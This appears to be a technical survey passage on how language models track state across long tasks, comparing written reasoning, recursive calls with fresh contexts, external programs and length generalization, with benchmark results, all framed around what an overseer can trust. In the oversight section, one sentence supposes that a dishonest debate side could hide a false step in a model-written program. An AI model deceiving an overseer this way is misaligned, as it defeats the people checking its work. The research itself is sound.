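A Turing machine is also a slow way to run an ordinary program, because it has to move its head along the tape to reach a distant value, whereas a normal computer jumps straight to an address. Translating a program of t steps through a Turing machine can take about t² tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about t × w² tokens, or t × w if the program never multiplies or divides. The number of bits in a memory address, w, grows only with the logarithm of n + t. For 10,000 steps and 20-bit addresses, ignoring constant factors, the three totals are 100 million, 4 million and 200,000 tokens.

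In this construction, the model records each change by writing an address and its new value, such as "cell 12: 5". To read cell 12 later, it finds the most recent entry with that address. The results hold for three modified transformers: one whose layers get slightly wider as the text gets longer, one that reasons in vectors instead of words, and one with an added recurrent layer.

Some questions need long reasoning even without a long chain of dependent steps. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a model of transformers in which only a fixed amount of information can cross from one part of the text to the rest during each pass. In that model, deciding whether a string of n bits has more 1s than 0s takes a number of reasoning tokens proportional to n. With any shorter chain, some pair of strings with different answers looks identical to the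 network at every step. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.2's reasoning grew roughly in line with the length of the input, and its accuracy dropped when its token budget was cut too far. Lee found similar growth in the room-swap test, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 28 to 31 reasoning tokens per swap, whether the document had 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps.

### How a state query becomes a lookup

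The pass that produces the answer has no more layers than any other. *Ceiling of a Task* uses this to prove that, by the end of the reasoning, a single pass must be able to compute the answer from the question and the written text. Any serial work too long for one pass must therefore be done in the text.

In experiments, small transformers that wrote the state after every update tracked rearrangements of five items without error for up to 128 updates. When the researchers replaced the written states with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Models trained to write only every second state, or fewer, also did no better than guessing. A designer should therefore ask for one written state per update, even if the transcript looks repetitive.

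The answer has to be in the text for ordinary mathematics problems too. Qwen3-32B solved 33% of a set of competition problems when it kept only the first half of its reasoning, and the answer already appeared in that half for 38% of the problems. Shuffling the sentences barely reduced accuracy, but shuffling the tokens reduced it as much as deleting the reasoning did, probably because the model could no longer find the sentence that gave the answer.

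Written reasoning fails when the model skips an update, writes a wrong state, or reaches its output limit before finishing. On one set of 30 StateBench problems with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 17 and got all 17 right, so its score was 57% because of the limit, not because of wrong answers.

A long transcript is also of little use if the model can see only the end of it. In *Transcript-Managed Transformers*, Salishev (2026) studied agents that see a fixed-size window and can only append to their transcripts or copy from what is visible. He proved that any fixed team of such agents can track only a finite number of states, however long their transcripts get, so they cannot, for example, check that brackets match when there is no limit on how deeply they nest. An agent that can also delete its newest block, which brings the previous one back into view, can match such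 brackets. With two such transcripts, it can compute anything a computer can. A tool that fetches old entries by number is a simpler remedy for an agent with a long log.

### Calls with fresh contexts

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) describes a model that can pause its work and call a copy of itself, which receives only a subquestion. When the copy finishes, it returns its answer to the caller and its intermediate work is discarded. Amplification has the same structure, apart from the distillation step.

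Recursion allows each context to stay short. Yang and colleagues proved that contexts of length S are enough for computations of up to about 2^S steps, whereas one unbroken chain of reasoning in the same space is limited to about S² steps. Much like the decomposition in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, their proof stores a step number and a tape position in each context and repeats subquestions unless the system saves the answers. The calls may also nest exponentially deep. Recursion doesn't help with long inputs either, because each call still has to read the part of the input it needs.

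Recursion with a fixed number of nested levels is no more powerful than a single context that the model periodically summarizes. Summarizing is enough for many state queries. In the cup game, for example, the summary only needs to record where the ball is.

Erasing finished work can also help a model that never calls a copy. In *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 59.5 million parameters to run programs in a small language, where each step looks up a value or rewrites a short expression. The system deleted the steps of each completed subcomputation and kept the result. The model got every token right on test programs, including one with 7,552 steps.

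The most extreme version makes new calls for every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each call to GPT-4.1-mini received the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, and accepted an answer once that answer was three votes ahead of any other, so each step took at least three calls. With 20 disks, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

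Voting works if the model is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one at every step, and the required lead in votes then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that this condition failed much sooner in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces change places. With one call per step, o4-mini could not get past the version with 143 moves, because it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps. Extra votes only confirmed the wrong move, and later calls received only the resulting position, so they could not correct it.

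When the votes disagree, Pushkin and Abbé have the model play eight moves ahead from the current and previous positions, and the system pools the votes. This let o4-mini reach the version with 195 moves. The difficult steps differed between models, which suggests that votes from several models would help too.

Recursive language models combine fresh contexts with code. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment. The main model starts with little more than the prompt's length and opening words, and writes code that searches the prompt, splits it into pieces, calls a model on each piece and collects the replies. Fetching line 7,310 takes one command, so the model doesn't have to count lines. On a test that requires comparing almost every pair of entries in a 32,000-token list, GPT-5 alone scored 0.1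 out of 100, and one level of calls raised the score to 58. Three levels raised it to 76, at an average cost of 39 cents per task, compared with 16 cents for GPT-5 alone.

### State outside the model

A program can also combine the state changes, as it did when Lee's models only listed the room swaps. Lee calls this division of work an exact-state layer. For five items, the program stores the current arrangement as a whole number and looks up each new one in a 120-by-120 table, so no rounding error can build up.

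Lee extracted the events from the models in two ways. For a model running on his own machine, he froze the weights and trained a small classifier to read each event from the activations in one of the middle layers. One pass over 262,140 tokens recovered all of the roughly 43,700 events in the text. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the classifier read all 299 test texts without error. A repeat on another machine had one failure in 299, and a third run, which cost about three cents per million events, had one in 473.

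For models available only through a provider's interface, Lee used the fifty-line lists described in the introduction, which took about eight output tokens per swap. On documents with 1,000 swaps, Sonnet 5.5 was as accurate with the lists as with reasoning, and the lists cut the median time from 136 seconds to 10 and the mean cost from 33 cents to 15.

The program applies a misread event just as it would a correct one, so Lee also tested ways of handling doubtful readings. The layer can apply the most likely reading and flag the state as provisional, or it can keep several candidate states until later evidence rules some out. In a replay of 24 known errors, keeping candidates never produced a wrong state labelled as exact, while a program that always took the most likely reading gave a wrong state at 89,964 positions. However, keeping candidates left between 74% and 99.7% of positions without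 an exact state in long texts that had no later evidence. The rule for keeping candidates would also have missed a further error, because the misreading had such high confidence. Skipping doubtful events is much worse, and in an early trial it cut accuracy on the final state from 80.2% to 1.5% or less.

The layer also needs events that fit its fixed set of updates. GPT-6.1 Terra correctly answered 94.7% of questions about ordinary conversations alone and 86.0% with the layer.

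### Do tools settle the matter?

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) started the argument by reporting that reasoning models failed on long puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, even when the prompt contained the algorithm. According to Pushkin and Abbé, critics replied that the same models could write a short Python function that printed the whole solution. On this view, the limits of a forward pass hardly matter, because a transformer can use a computer to run the code it writes.

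There is now good evidence for this view. On the hardest level of StateBench, GPT-6 Sol solved none of 30 long problems by reasoning and 27 when Lee let it run code. A pattern-matching program solved all fifteen of Lee's room-swap documents without a model, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), a single tool call was often enough for a 30-billion-parameter model to succeed at depth 127, far beyond the point where reasoning alone had failed. The benefit came from running the code, since the model gained little when the researchers left a working program and its output in the conversation but turned off execution.

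Tools can also take over positional indexing. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), a command that lists every place where a given name occurs let recurrent models work through graphs of 1,000 nodes.

This case is convincing for updates that a program can carry out, and a designer should give those updates to a program. Meyerson and colleagues agree that code could solve their puzzle. They chose it to measure how reliably models carry out steps, since many real steps have no code to replace them.

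Those steps are judgements in words. A program can store a contract clause, number it and fetch it, but it cannot decide whether the clause is fair. Zhang and colleagues tested this on OOLONG, where a model has to sort a long list of questions by type and then answer a question about the totals. GPT-5 alone scored 44. It scored 36 when it could write code that could not call a model, and 56 when the code could call GPT-5-mini on pieces of the list. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) found the same divide after training. Code alone was enough for following links through a graph, but for OOLONG the model also had to call itself on each piece.

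Lee's hardest test shows how weak the reading step can be. He took comments from software projects, such as "moving this to the next release", and asked for the value the project then recorded. A hand-written parser was right 4.6% of the time, a model trained for the task was right 68.8% of the time, and guessing from how often each value occurred in the training projects was right 61.0% of the time. When Lee allowed the trained model to answer only if it was very confident, it made no mistakes, but it answered just 22 of 500.

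Judgements can also depend on the state. "Ana and Ben swap rooms" means the same thing whichever rooms they are in, so a model can read many such lines in any order. But a model can't interpret "Restore the clause as it stood before the last objection" without knowing what has happened so far. A program can supply that history, but then each model call has to wait for the one before it.

So which side of the dispute is right depends on what kind of work the overseer is checking. In an agent's run, a program can track the files and account balances. In a contract review, it can track versions and cross-references, but the model still has to make most of the important decisions.

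### What the overseer must trust

An overseer who relies on written reasoning trusts that each state follows from the one before, but a right answer is only weak evidence of this. Yang and colleagues trained small models to decide who wins from a position in Go on a 4-by-4 board. A model that wrote one long chain named the right winner 96.9% of the time, but when the researchers replayed its search move by move, only 81.6% of its attempts were both right and valid. The recursive version named the right winner 99.2% of the time, and 96.9% of its attempts were both right and valid.

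The overseer can check the steps only if the transcript contains them. As *Ceiling of a Task* points out, a checker that makes one pass can grade a transcript if every entry follows directly from a few earlier ones. If an entry skips a long stretch of serial work, the checker would have to redo that work.

Recursive calls remove evidence by design, because the caller sees the answer but not the work behind it. The overseer should save the question and full reply from every call so that it can check them later. It also has to trust how the main model split the task, because if a piece was never assigned to a call, there is no wrong answer to reveal the omission.

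When a program holds the state, the overseer relies on the program being correct, the log being complete and the model reading each event correctly. A designer can write and test one program in advance. If the model writes a new program for each task, the overseer also has to review that program, and in a debate a dishonest side could hide a false step in it.

This arrangement suits debate in one respect, because if both sides accept the log and the program, they can disagree only about how to read particular events. The verifier then answers a question such as "which two people does edit 7,310 name?", and the program computes everything that follows from the answer.

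### A log of 10,000 edits

Suppose a log records 10,000 edits to a room plan for five people. Each edit swaps two people and takes 30 tokens, so the log is 300,000 tokens long. An overseer wants the final plan and may later ask for the plan after any earlier edit.

With written reasoning, one call reads the log and writes the plan after every edit. With fresh contexts, 200 calls each work out the combined effect of 50 edits, and another 199 calls merge these results in pairs. With an external program, 200 calls each list the swaps in 50 edits, and the program applies them.

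The table assumes 28 reasoning tokens per edit and eight tokens per listed swap, in line with Lee's figures for Sonnet. It also assumes 300 tokens of instructions and other input per call when there are many calls, and 100 tokens of reasoning per merge. It uses Lee's prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

| | Written reasoning | Fresh contexts | External program |
|---|---|---|---|
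| Calls | 1 | 399 | 200 |
| Tokens read | 300,000 | 420,000 | 360,000 |
| Tokens written | 280,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Longest context | 580,000 | About 3,200 | About 2,200 |
| Cost | $3.40 | $3.80 | $1.50 |
| Where it can fail | Finding the next edit, 10,000 times; applying it, 10,000 times | The same within each block of 50, plus 199 merges | Reading an edit, 10,000 times; the program itself |
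| Plan after edit 7,310 | Look it up in the reasoning | Merge the first 146 blocks, then apply ten edits | Look it up in a saved table |
| Repairing an error at edit 7,310 | Redo the rest, about 75,000 tokens | Redo one block and up to eight merges | Correct one entry and rerun the program |

The first column is the most speculative because it extrapolates a rate measured on 1,000 swaps to 10,000. Handling each edit in a separate call, with three votes per edit, would take at least 30,000 calls. If every edit uses the same wording, a parser can read the log without using any model tokens.

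If the log contains free-form comments about which release a task belongs to, and the model reads them as well as Lee's trained reader did, about 3,100 of the 10,000 readings will be wrong, whichever column the designer chooses. If each comment sets a new value, the final answer still has about a 69% chance of being right, however long the log is.

Processing is slower if the model needs the current value to interpret each comment, as with "push it back one more". The program can still store the value and pass it to the model, but the 10,000 calls have to run in sequence, which takes more than eight hours at three seconds per call.

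## Training for tasks longer than the examples

Nobody can supply correct answers for work too long to check, so a model that helps oversee such work has to learn from shorter examples. Suppose reviewers can agree on what a contract says after 50 amendments, but not after 5,000. A designer can train a model on the 50-amendment cases but has to hope it is also right on the long ones. If the updates follow exact rules, a program can label examples of any length, so length generalization matters most where each step needs judgement.

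### What a model can express and what training finds

A transformer that can solve a task at every length may still not learn to do so from short examples. With suitable weights, it can compute the parity of a string of any length. But if the training strings have at most 20 bits, a network with a separate method for each length fits them as well as one with a general method, and training may produce either.

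In 2023 Zhou, Bradley and colleagues defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations transformers learn easily. A RASP-L program can look for an earlier token that matches the current one, but it can do almost no arithmetic on positions. They conjectured that a transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out simpler programs that work only on short inputs. In line with this, in their experiments transformers generalized on finding the most common item in a list, but not on parity or ordinary addition. Addition improved when the researchers put matching labels beside the digits.

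The conjecture didn't define "short" or "probably". In 2024 Xinting Huang, Andy Yang and colleagues proved a formal version using a related language, C-RASP, whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition, then add and compare the counts. The theorem is about an idealized learner that picks the simplest network, by a particular measure, from all those that are correct on inputs up to length n/2. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for all large enough n the chosen network is also correct on inputs up to length n.

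Majority and parity fall on opposite sides of this line:

- **Majority** asks whether a string has more 1s than 0s. A C-RASP program counts both and compares them. A transformer can average the bits and check whether the result is above one half, and that threshold is the same at every length.
- **Parity** asks whether the number of 1s is odd, and no C-RASP program can answer it. Changing any single bit changes the answer, but it moves the average by only 1/n. That is 5 percentage points for 20 bits and 0.1 for 1,000, so a network that learned to tell the averages of short strings apart has no reason to separate those of long ones.

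(Tomlinson and colleagues' proof that majority needs long reasoning assumes that too little information can cross the text to carry an exact average.)

No C-RASP program can always report the latest value written to a variable, either. So the guarantee doesn't cover even overwriting tasks, the second easiest of the four levels of state, in a single forward pass. With written reasoning, each pass only has to find and apply one update, and if the updates are labeled, finding one only requires matching its label.

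### Separate solutions for separate lengths

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much of what a model learns at one length carries over to another. The task was to add a list of numbers modulo m. For each setting, they searched for the smallest training set from which at least one of 15 runs learned the task almost perfectly. The searches took over 200,000 training runs.

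The six-layer transformer read the whole list and then wrote out the running totals. With m = 5 and lists of up to ten numbers, how many training examples it needed depended heavily on the lengths of those examples.

| Lengths in the training set | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| Ten only | 30 |
| Two to ten, in equal shares | About 1,100 |
| All the shortest lists first, then the next shortest, and so on | About 2.4 million |

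The last figure is close to 2,441,400, the number of different lists with two to nine numbers. Apparently the transformer could not handle ten numbers until lists of ten began to appear in the training set, no matter how many shorter lists it had seen. The same thing happened with m = 20 and lists of up to five numbers. There are 168,400 shorter lists, and the transformer needed about 168,600 examples.

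A recurrent network that gave each running total as it read the list needed only 26 examples for m = 5. There are 25 lists of two numbers, and together they show every possible update once. The network seems to have learned the update and reused it at every length.

Ebrahimi and colleagues summarize this with a sharing factor,

κ = (N_2 + N_3 + … + N_L) / N_joint.

A model that handles only length n needs N_n examples, and one model that handles every length from 2 to L needs N_joint. κ is the sum of the N_n divided by N_joint, so a value above 1 means that learning one length helps with the others. For lengths up to ten, κ was 0.28 for the transformer with written totals, so a single model needed about 3.6 times as many examples as nine separate models combined. κ was well above 1 for recurrent networks that gave the totals as they read. The pattern was the same for rearrangements of five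 items.

On lists twice as long as any in training, the transformers scored close to chance in every setting. This may be partly because the models were based on GPT-2, which normally learns a separate vector for each position, leaving the vectors beyond the training length untrained. Untrained vectors don't explain the low sharing factor, which covers only lengths that were in the training data. Recurrent networks also failed on the longer lists when they had to read the whole list before writing any totals, probably because their fixed-size memory couldn't hold all the inputs.

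### Learning from occasional glimpses of the state

Ordinary training text rarely gives the state after every step. A program's log, for example, shows a variable's value only now and then. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* with traces of Python sessions that shuffle five variables and occasionally print part of the result.

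Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained transformer, was first fine-tuned on traces of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables, accuracy fell as the gap between prints grew from one command to four. When each command could rearrange all five variables, the model never learned the task.

They then trained three models with 280 million parameters from scratch, on traces of 8 to 64 commands with a print after every one, two, four or eight. The transformer failed to learn to track the state, and so did DeltaNet, a relative of the Gated DeltaNet described earlier, when its write strength was limited to 1. With a write strength of up to 2, DeltaNet learned to track the state and was still reliable on 128 commands with a print after every sixteenth. In that network, a single head in layer 12 kept its write strength close to 2, the value that lets one step carry out a swap. Reducing that head's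 range ruined the predictions, while reducing the range of any other head in that layer made no difference.

Recurrence is less dependable when the log doesn't fully record what happened. Suppose a line swaps two variables with probability one half, and a later print rules out some of the possible arrangements. The network then has to store a probability for each arrangement and rescale them after every print, which a linear network can't do as it goes. Siems and colleagues constructed sequences in which each such cycle halves a stored value, so after 20 cycles about a millionth of it is left. An agent's log can contain steps like this, for example when a command calls an outside service and doesn't record the reply.

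### Adding recurrence to a transformer

Two other methods build a reusable update into a model that still trains largely in parallel. In next-latent prediction, a small second network learns to predict the transformer's next internal state from its current one and the next token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, tried this on sequences of 12 rearrangements of five items, each made by an even number of swaps. Their two-layer transformer failed beyond 12 steps, and an ordinary one failed even when trained on sequences of 36 steps. But the small network, running by itself after the first token, was more than 95% accurate at 36 steps. To get this benefit, a designer therefore has to use the small network to track the state.

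A prefix-scannable model merges blocks of text in pairs, as in the eight-swap table, using the same learned network for every merge. While reading, it keeps at most one summary for each power-of-two block size. After 13 tokens, it holds summaries of the first eight, the next four and the last one. In *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, with one layer for merging and one for answering, on sequences of 4 to 18 rearrangements of five items. Its error rate stayed low beyond 160 rearrangements. A 12-layer GPT-2 and a 370-million-parameter Mamba, a recurrent model, began failing at much shorter lengths.

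### A theorem about learned written reasoning

Ordinary transformers that write out the states can also generalize to longer problems if they can easily find each update. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved this for a one-layer transformer with no position encoding, trained by gradient descent. Each problem is a list of lines such as x_1 = g_1(x_0) and x_2 = g_2(x_1), where each g is an update, followed by the value of x_0. The model writes the value of x_1, then x_2, and so on. The variable names are random, and no two variables in a problem share a name.

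For each new value, attention has to fetch the last value and the line that contains the next update. A feed-forward network then applies the update, which is the same job at any length. Attention gets harder as the problem grows, because every extra line draws some of it away. If a share ε goes to the wrong lines in a two-step problem, the share in a problem of L steps is at most about

ε_L ≤ L / (L + 1/ε),

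leaving out constant factors. If ε is 0.001, this gives 9% for 100 steps and 50% for 1,000. How far the model generalizes therefore depends on how sharply its attention focused during training.

That in turn depends on the algebra of the task. In some tasks, called simply transitive, exactly one update leads from any state to any other. Adding modulo 6 is an example, since only adding 3 takes 1 to 4. Huang and colleagues proved that for these tasks, training on problems of one and two steps is enough to solve problems of up to about d^c steps, where d is the number of different tokens and c is some constant between 0 and 1. If c were one half, a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens would allow about 100 steps.

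When the task is to follow one ball under five cups, 24 of the 120 possible shuffles take the ball from place 1 to place 2. The model may therefore attend to the wrong shuffle and still write the right place, so training does less to concentrate its attention on the right one. For this task, the theorem guarantees only that a model trained on up to 2^k steps can handle twice as many, 2^(k+1), with a form of self-training described below.

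Lucky matches probably don't fully explain the difference between the two tasks, because a random wrong update gives the right answer about as often in both: one time in five with the cups and one time in six when adding modulo 6. In the proof, the feed-forward network also weighs updates and states unequally in the cup task, which makes it harder to split attention evenly between them.

In the experiments, the models trained on five-step problems. The one that added modulo 6 was nearly perfect at 160 steps, while the one that tracked shuffles failed at much shorter lengths. The models had to build on their own earlier values, so these tests were stricter than the theorem, where each step is scored as if all the earlier values were right.

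This seems to contradict the results of Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose transformers also wrote out running totals but failed at twice the training length. The most likely reason for the difference is positional indexing. Their transformers had to find a number by its position in an unlabelled list, such as the seventh, whereas here the model can find the next update by looking for the last variable name. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the lines, attention still followed the names. Each name could also occur in short training problems, so long problems contained no unfamiliar names.

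The theorem covers a very small network with restricted attention, and its guarantees hold as the vocabulary grows without limit. It can't give a safe length for a particular language model, but it supports labelling the updates.

### What each remedy needs

Training on short cases before long ones is the simplest remedy. The 2018 amplification experiments increased the size of the cases step by step, and Wang and colleagues proved that training on shorter compositions can make longer ones learnable. But a curriculum only helps a model learn the lengths included in the curriculum. Training on the 2.4 million short lists described above did not help the transformer with lists of the next length up.

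A looped transformer can run its layers for more rounds on longer problems. Every round uses the same weights, so it can't learn separate layers for each stage. *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a three-layer looped model with an ordinary transformer that wrote out its reasoning. Both were perfect on arithmetic with up to 15 operators. Beyond that, the ordinary model's accuracy fell quickly, while the looped model's stayed much higher up to 25 operators, the most tested.

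The designer has to tell a looped model how many rounds to run. Yu and colleagues set the number from the length of the problem, which is easy for arithmetic but not for a question about a contract. They therefore use the looped model to write training solutions for an ordinary model. They first train the looped model to produce one line of reasoning per round, so "3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3" becomes "6 + 6 ÷ 3", then "6 + 2", then "8". They then have it solve longer problems.

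| Remedy | What it needs | Longest training case | Longest case reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum | Correct answers at every length | The longest case with a known answer | The same |
| DeltaNet, write strength up to 2 | A different architecture and some visible states | 64 commands | 128 commands |
| Next-latent prediction | An extra training objective, and a second network to track the state | 12 steps | 36 steps |
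| Prefix-scannable model | A different architecture | 18 steps | Over 160 steps |
| Looped transformer | The right number of rounds for each problem | 15 operators | 25 operators |
| Self-training | A model that is already right on slightly longer cases | 40 steps, with true answers only for 5 | 160 steps |

The lengths are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. All the models were small, and none of the experiments involved judgements in ordinary language.

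### Self-training on rising lengths

In self-training, a model labels cases slightly longer than those it has trained on, then trains on its own labels. Huang and colleagues used self-training for the five-cup task. They trained a model on five-step problems with true answers, had it solve ten-step problems, and trained it on those solutions. They then did the same for 20 and 40 steps. The final model was nearly perfect up to 160 steps, about as good as the one that added modulo 6. Going from 5 steps to 5,000 would take ten doublings.

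Amplification also turns a model's present ability into training data for harder questions, but its overseer splits each question first, so the model never has to answer a question longer than those it has already learned to answer. In self-training, the model works through the longer problem without an overseer or splitting rule, but it must already generalize to slightly longer problems before each round begins. Amplification keeps getting basic facts from an oracle, while self-training gets no outside information after the first round.

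Errors enter self-training when the model labels the longer cases. If it gets one step in a thousand wrong, about 4% of its 40-step solutions will contain a mistake, rising to 72% at 1,280 steps, five doublings later. If the next model trains on every state, a 1,280-step solution with one wrong step still gives it 1,279 correct updates, but if it trains only on the final answer, as in distillation, the whole label may be wrong.

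Training on many examples may partly cancel out random errors, but it reinforces consistent ones. A model that always misreads one kind of amendment, for example, will label it wrongly every time. The proof avoids this problem because its self-training rounds use only the first two states of each longer problem, which the model already gets right. The experiments trained the model on complete solutions, but the updates were simple enough for the labels to stay reliable.

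A designer can check the labels a model makes for itself before training on them. Where updates follow exact rules, a program can test every step. Where steps require judgement, people can review a random sample, since a single step is no harder to review in a long solution than in a short one. The designer can also have the model solve the same problem again by splitting it into parts, then discard cases where the two answers differ. This check can miss errors, because a model that misreads a step may misread it both times.

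### Choosing the training lengths

The safest choice is to avoid length generalization. If every call handles a block of 50 updates, the designer can train the model on blocks of exactly 50 and pad the last one with updates that change nothing. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that training on a single length took far fewer examples than training on a mixture, 30 instead of 1,100 in the case above. Merging the blocks requires its own training examples, but each merge also has a fixed size.

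If the lengths must vary, the training set should cover every length up to the longest that anyone can label, with plenty of examples near the top, because short ones are easy to produce and can crowd out the long ones. The designer should also hold out some lengths from training, including one in the middle of the range and some at about twice the maximum. Step labels should start from random numbers, so that a 20-step example sometimes runs from step 881 to step 900. Otherwise, a label like "Step 900" may first appear when the model is in real use.

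For self-training, doubling the length each round is a reasonable starting point for the cup task because the theorem covers it. For other tasks, the designer should measure accuracy at the next length on a few checked cases before each round, and increase the length by less if accuracy has dropped.

Several signs suggest that a model has learned a separate solution for each length:

- Accuracy collapses just past the longest training case, instead of declining gradually.
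- The model fails at a length left out of the middle of the range, although it handles the lengths on either side.
- Each new length needs about as many examples as the last one did, or makes the model worse at lengths it had already learned.
- Adding updates that change nothing also changes the answer.
- The model gives the right state after step 5 of a 10-step transcript, but not after the same five steps at the start of a 40-step one.

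If a model's weights are open, the designer can also measure how much attention it gives to the correct update. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the model that tracked shuffles gave less attention to the correct update late in long problems, while the model that added modulo 6 showed no comparable decline.

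## Testing a model on the three queries

Before building a scheme, a designer should find out how well the model answers the queries the scheme will make. Public benchmarks for state, lookup and location queries give a rough idea of how well current models answer them. But scores vary widely with the wording of the questions and the choice of steps, so the designer also needs a test that matches the scheme.

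### Three tests from one process

A program can generate all three tests for any process that follows exact rules. For the cup game, the program picks a starting place and some random swaps, computes the true place after each swap and writes a transcript. In half the transcripts, it then changes one entry and recomputes the later ones from the false entry, so only one step breaks the rules.

| Query | What the model receives | Right answer | Shortcut to rule out |
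|---|---|---|---|
| State | The starting place and the swaps | The true place after step i | Reading the answer from a transcript |
| Lookup | The whole transcript | The place that the transcript gives for step i | Tracking the ball instead of finding the entry |
| Location | The whole transcript | The number of the faulty step, or "none" | Guessing from the position or style of a step |

The lookup test should include many questions about false entries. If every entry were true, a model could ignore the transcript, track the ball itself and get every answer right. The state test should include many questions about steps in the middle of the list, because overseers ask about such steps and the test would otherwise miss a model that stops at the wrong swap.

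### StateBench

StateBench, from *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, is the most thorough public test of state queries. It covers the four levels of difficulty described earlier: write-once, overwriting, self-reference and swaps. Each problem gives starting values for up to 16 variables and a list of 8 to 64,000 assignments, and the model has to find the final value of every variable.

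The researchers generate a swap problem first and derive the other three from it, so all four have the same number of variables and the same assignment positions. The table shows this for a single swap, which takes three assignments and a spare variable, t. The starting values are a = 3, b = 5 and t = 7, and sums wrap around at 100.

| Level | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 | Assignment 3 | Final a, b, t |
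|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | t ← a | a ← b | b ← t | 5, 3, 3 |
| Self-reference | t ← t + 96 | a ← a + 2 | b ← b + 98 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Overwrite | t ← 3 | a ← 5 | b ← 3 | 5, 3, 3 |
| Write once | t ← 7 | a ← 3 | b ← 5 | 3, 5, 7 |

The write-once version repeats the starting values, so any mention of a variable gives the correct answer. In the overwriting version, the model only has to find the latest assignment to each variable. Both tasks are close to looking up a variable by name, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can combine updates.

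Every problem comes in six formats: computer code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes, people in rooms, status lights, and "magic numbers" scattered through an essay. The magic-number format copies RULER, an older test of long-context ability.

**Models trained from scratch.** The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. The transformers learned the write-once and overwriting levels at the training lengths. Without a position encoding, they got worse as soon as problems exceeded those lengths, but with RoPE they stayed accurate up to about ten times the training length. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent network, was perfect on the three easier levels up to 64,000 assignments. It also learned swaps at the training lengths, and the version with a write strength of up to 2 stayed accurate up to about ten times those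 lengths. Hybrids of the two architectures performed much like Gated DeltaNet.

The open models trained on ordinary text chose among five possible final states, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The two largest, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3 Hybrid (7 billion parameters each), answered only about 90% of overwriting problems correctly, and did worse on long ones. On swaps, no model beat guessing at any length, even though the researchers counted only each model's results in its best format.

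Small models were nearly perfect on write-once problems in the magic-number format but close to guessing on the same problems in a spreadsheet. A designer should therefore test a model in the exact wording the scheme will use.

**Frontier models.** Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to write out the final state, so guessing would almost never work. All four did well on the write-once and overwriting levels. On the self-reference and swap levels, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

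This result is hard to interpret because the researchers do not report, in the main text or the appendix, how much the models could reason or whether they could run code. The models may have lost track of the state or run out of tokens. StateBench problems take roughly 15 to 25 tokens per assignment, so an input of 10,000 tokens has about 400 to 670 assignments and one of 64,000 tokens has about 2,600 to 4,300. In Lee's room-swap test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 28 reasoning tokens per swap. At that rate, the shorter input would take 11,000 to 19,000 reasoning tokens and the longer one 72,000 to 120,000. A limit of a few tens of thousands of tokens would therefore produce a collapse in this range.

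In Lee's StateBench runs, every answer that Claude Opus 5.5 finished was right, which suggests the token limit explains at least part of the collapse. GPT-6 Sol solved most of the long problems once it could run code. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to what these models can do with enough tokens or with tools. Anyone who repeats the test should set the token limit, decide whether to allow code, and count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones.

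### Long runs of simple steps

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures how many easy steps a model can carry out before it makes a mistake. The model is given a dictionary that pairs common words with numbers. In each turn, it receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task therefore requires no planning or outside knowledge.

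If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes H steps with probability s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 99%, a model has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, and with p = 99.9%, about 693. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore make a model useful for much longer tasks.

Real models did worse than this formula predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier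 answer was wrong. An overseer's model will often have to read transcripts with errors, so a designer should also include them in the state test.

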